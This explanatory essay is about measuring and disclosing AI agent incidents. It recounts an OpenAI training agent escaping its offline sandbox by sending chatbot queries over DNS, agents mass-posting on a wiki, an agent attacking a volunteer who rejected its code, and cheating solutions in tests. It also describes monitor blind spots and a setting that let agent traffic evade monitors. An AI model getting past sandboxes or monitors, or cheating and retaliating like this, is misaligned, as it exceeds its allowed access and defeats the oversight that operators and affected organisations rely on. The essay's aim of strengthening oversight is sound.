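A control chart is useless for events that should almost never happen. If the operator has seen one severe event in a million runs, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 per million. Waiting for a better estimate means waiting for more of these events to happen, but one can be enough to show that a safeguard doesn't work.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. OpenAI had meant to give it only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to reach search engines and a public chatbot directly. It then found that it could reach the live internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up website addresses. It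 used DNS queries to ask the chatbot for the capital of France, got an answer, and sent 18 more questions.

OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. In its safety case, the argument that the training was safe enough to carry out, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption, and a later review cast doubt on the second because it found other cases of outside access through DNS that OpenAI's monitoring had rated as less serious than they were.

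Pausing is expensive, so an operator should decide in advance which events justify it even if they happen only once. These might include any event that disproves an assumption in the safety case, gives an agent access to an outside organisation's systems, or involves tampering with a monitor. For each one, the operator should write down which runs must stop and what has to be true before they restart. OpenAI's conditions for restarting were confirming that the gap was closed and doing further security testing.

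### Response times

Four measures describe how quickly an operator deals with an event:

- Time to detect runs from the first harmful action to the first alert.
- Time to acknowledge runs from the alert until a person takes responsibility for it.
- Time to stop runs from the acknowledgement until the agent can no longer act.
- Time to notify runs from the discovery of the event until the operator tells each affected organisation.

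With these starting points, the first three add up to the whole time during which the agent could do harm. Some companies may measure time to stop from the alert instead, so a published figure should include its start and end points. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* gives clock times for the September incident:

| Step | Time | Since the previous step |
|---|---:|---:|
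| First reply from the chatbot | 9:50:23 | |
| Highest-priority alert | 10:02:11 | 12 minutes |
| A person acknowledges the alert | by 10:05:11 | under 3 minutes |
| OpenAI stops the run manually | 12:34:30 | about 2½ hours |

The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. More than 90% of the 2 hours and 44 minutes passed after a person acknowledged the alert. A faster monitor could have saved at most 12 minutes, while a clear rule that the reviewer stops the run before investigating could have saved over two hours.

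The detection time also depends on the starting point. The agent had made several blocked or failed attempts before it got its first reply. Detection took longer than 12 minutes when measured from the earliest attempt, and an alert at that point might have prevented the event.

To measure the time to stop, the operator should use evidence that the agent has actually stopped, such as the end of its network traffic. OpenAI's developer documentation warns that a pause registered by its safety system doesn't confirm that execution stopped or that earlier actions were reversed. Detection times need similar care. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of completion. A harmful action at the start of a ten-hour run could therefore go undetected for more than ten hours.

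Average detection times also leave out events that nobody detected. Suppose the imagined operator's monitor detects half of its 300 confirmed events within 12 minutes. Those 150 events are only 30% of the estimated 500 that occurred. The operator should therefore report the share of the estimated total that it detected within a fixed time, such as an hour.

Reporting detection time and notification time separately shows where a delay arose. According to the dates in Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach in Australia and another 30 to tell Australia about it, 84 days in total.

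### Setting a limit

An operator can calculate the highest acceptable rate from the harm it will tolerate and the number of runs:

limit = tolerated events / runs

Suppose a moderate event costs $2,000 on average to put right, and the operator will accept $100,000 of such costs a month. At a million runs a month, the limit is 50 moderate events per million runs. If the workload doubles, the limit has to fall to 25 per million to keep the total harm the same. This calculation covers only the operator's own costs, so the operator also has to decide how much harm to outsiders it will accept, and the outsiders may disagree.

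The operator might tolerate one severe event in ten years, or one in 120 million runs. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was below that limit would take 360 million runs without a severe event, or 30 years of work. The operator can't verify the limit by counting events in time for the result to be useful, so it has to rely on restricting what agents can do, testing each safeguard and treating every near-miss as a warning.

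Staff can meet any target for confirmed events without making the agents safer. They can raise the monitor's threshold, review fewer flags, or decide that failed attempts aren't "significant". If the imagined operator's staff reviewed a random half of the flags, confirmed events would fall from 300 to about 150.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. According to Mediafax, some alerts at OpenAI had too low a severity because the agent hadn't obtained the information it wanted, and reviewers took this as a sign that its attempt to get outside access had failed. In fact, it had sent requests to outside services. A company with a target for serious alerts would have had even less reason to question the reviewers' conclusion.

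A better rule compares the limit with the upper end of the interval for the estimated total. Suppose the limit for all events is 650. The audited month's estimate was 500, but its interval extended to 1,021, so the operator can't claim to be within the limit. An audit of 100,000 runs that found 20 events would give the same estimate but an upper end of 608, so the operator would pass. Under this rule, auditing more runs helps an operator whose agents are safe enough to meet the limit.

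The rule doesn't stop staff from narrowing the definition of an event. To prevent that, a team whose performance doesn't depend on the count should control the definition. When the definition changes, the team should publish counts under both versions for several months.

### What the public figures count

The most detailed public count comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts in which users shared screenshots or links showing AI systems misbehaving. They looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users didn't intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

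| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first check by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The 698 incidents include disobedience without concealment, so not all of them are cases of scheming. About three quarters had the lowest qualifying score of 5, and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer rejected an agent's code contribution to a widely used software library, and the agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer.

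The score came from Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed well with two human experts on 52 test posts. But 52 posts are far too few to measure specificity at this scale. If the model wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless posts, about 365 of the 895 would be false positives.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, between the first and last months of the study, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Posts that passed the first check rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But nobody knows how many agent runs the posters had. If runs had tripled and users had become 63% more likely to post a convincing screenshot, incidents would have risen 4.9-fold with no change in the agents' behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also mention greater use and attention as possible explanations.

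This method selects for misbehaviour that a user notices, finds surprising and can show in a picture. It provides good evidence that certain behaviours occur outside laboratories, and a sudden rise in reports could be an early warning. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare it with the British scheme through which patients report side effects of medicines, which has the same strengths and also lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

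METR's catalogue of 44 incidents overrepresents companies that publish detailed accounts and incidents that METR found interesting. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 44, which mostly reflects Anthropic's detailed reporting. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, where it chose the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Companies shared two anonymously, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

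Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents includes only incidents that somebody made public. IT Brew reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and that the root cause was fully disclosed in 24% of cases. The median probably understates the delay, because the ledger omits incidents that companies haven't yet disclosed or never will. For example, an incident that began on 1 September 2026 could be in the ledger by 30 October only if it was disclosed within 59 days.

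The largest figure, the "tens of thousands" of incidents that Axios reported, has the loosest definition. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that it includes failed attempts and cases from tests that deliberately pushed models to misbehave. Axios's sources also mention hundreds of thousands of test runs, but these numbers are too imprecise to give a usable rate. The rate could be 2% (20,000 cases in 900,000 runs) or 60% (90,000 in 150,000).

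Surveys of companies measure the share of companies that had an incident, rather than the share of runs. *Your Agents Are Already Out of Bounds* reports, citing the security vendor Akeyless, that 88% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. That would imply one incident in about 4,700 runs if every company had 10,000 runs a year, or one in about 4.7 million if every company had 10 million. The survey's results also depend on who answered and what they suspected, and its average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent excludes those still undetected.

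Percentage improvements can be just as hard to interpret without the starting rate. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than two earlier models. That could describe a fall from 20% to 3% or from 0.2% to 0.03%. A company with a million runs a month would still have 30,000 runs with such attempts in the first case and 300 in the second.

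### What developers could publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how developers report on monitors that review agents' actions afterwards. It concludes that outsiders can't judge from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish how well this monitoring works. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard a flag before any person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything employees had noticed, but employees may have noticed only the obvious cases.

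GovAI recommends that developers:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
3. report the share of those that the reviewers then escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

The recommendations cover the whole process because losses at each stage compound. If monitors flag 90% of attacks, later filters keep 80% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 85% of what they see, the company acts on only 61% of attacks. The fifth recommendation is the hardest to check, since nobody knows exactly what a real attack by a capable model would look like.

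These figures would measure how well a company can detect harm, but not how much harm there is. To calculate a rate, outsiders would also need the number of runs, the number of confirmed events by severity, and the results of a random audit of unflagged runs. With those, they could do the same calculation as the imagined operator.

Developers don't yet share a standard for disclosing individual incidents either. In September 2026, researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* quotes the company as saying it was "past time"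 to define when and how to share incidents.

### Assessors inside the company

Published figures are only as reliable as the developer's records, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Banks, nuclear plants and food producers already have inspectors on site.

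The early trials suggest that this access helps. While testing Anthropic's monitoring, METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so monitors were much less likely to read it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider with only the company's coverage figure could not have found it.

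Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors work continuously and examine at least the monitoring of agents, the security controls on them and the models' alignment. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, including their evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer hadn't yet addressed. The developer could remove sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and the assessors would say whether a removal affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such assessors.

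The independence of these assessments depends on their terms. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These would reassure a nervous company, but the published assessments would then come disproportionately from companies with good results. The terms could at least require a company to announce that it had withdrawn. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and working inside one developer leaves them less time to test other models.

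### Objections to detailed figures

Companies have reason to worry that detailed figures would expose their weaknesses. If a developer reported that its monitor caught 90% of file deletions but only 20% of misleading emails, an attacker would know to try misleading emails. Future models might also learn about the gap from their training data. Some details also belong to other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that organisations should decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities that OpenAI's agents found in their systems.

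This argument supports withholding or delaying technical details, but it is a weak reason to withhold the number of runs, the size of an audit or an overall interval. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a company read 10,000 unflagged transcripts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes what an incident report should contain from what a company should keep for investigators who ask for it. Similarly, embedded assessors could see the sensitivity for each kind of attack and publish only whether it met an agreed standard.

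The other objection is that publishing these figures puts companies at a disadvantage if they look harder for harmful events. Suppose two companies each have 500 events, and one confirms 360 while the other confirms 100. If a newspaper compared confirmed events, the more careful company would look more than three times as dangerous. Publishing estimated totals removes much of this unfairness, because both estimates should be close to 500 and the careful company's interval would be narrower. But journalists may still quote the confirmed events, and a company that never audits its unflagged runs can't produce a credible estimate of its total.

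Legal risk adds to the penalty, since assessors' findings could, as Charnock and colleagues point out, become evidence in court. This happened with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. If assessments stay voluntary, companies that accept them take on risks that others avoid. Requiring the same basic figures from every developer would reduce that disadvantage, and a missing audit would then count against a company.
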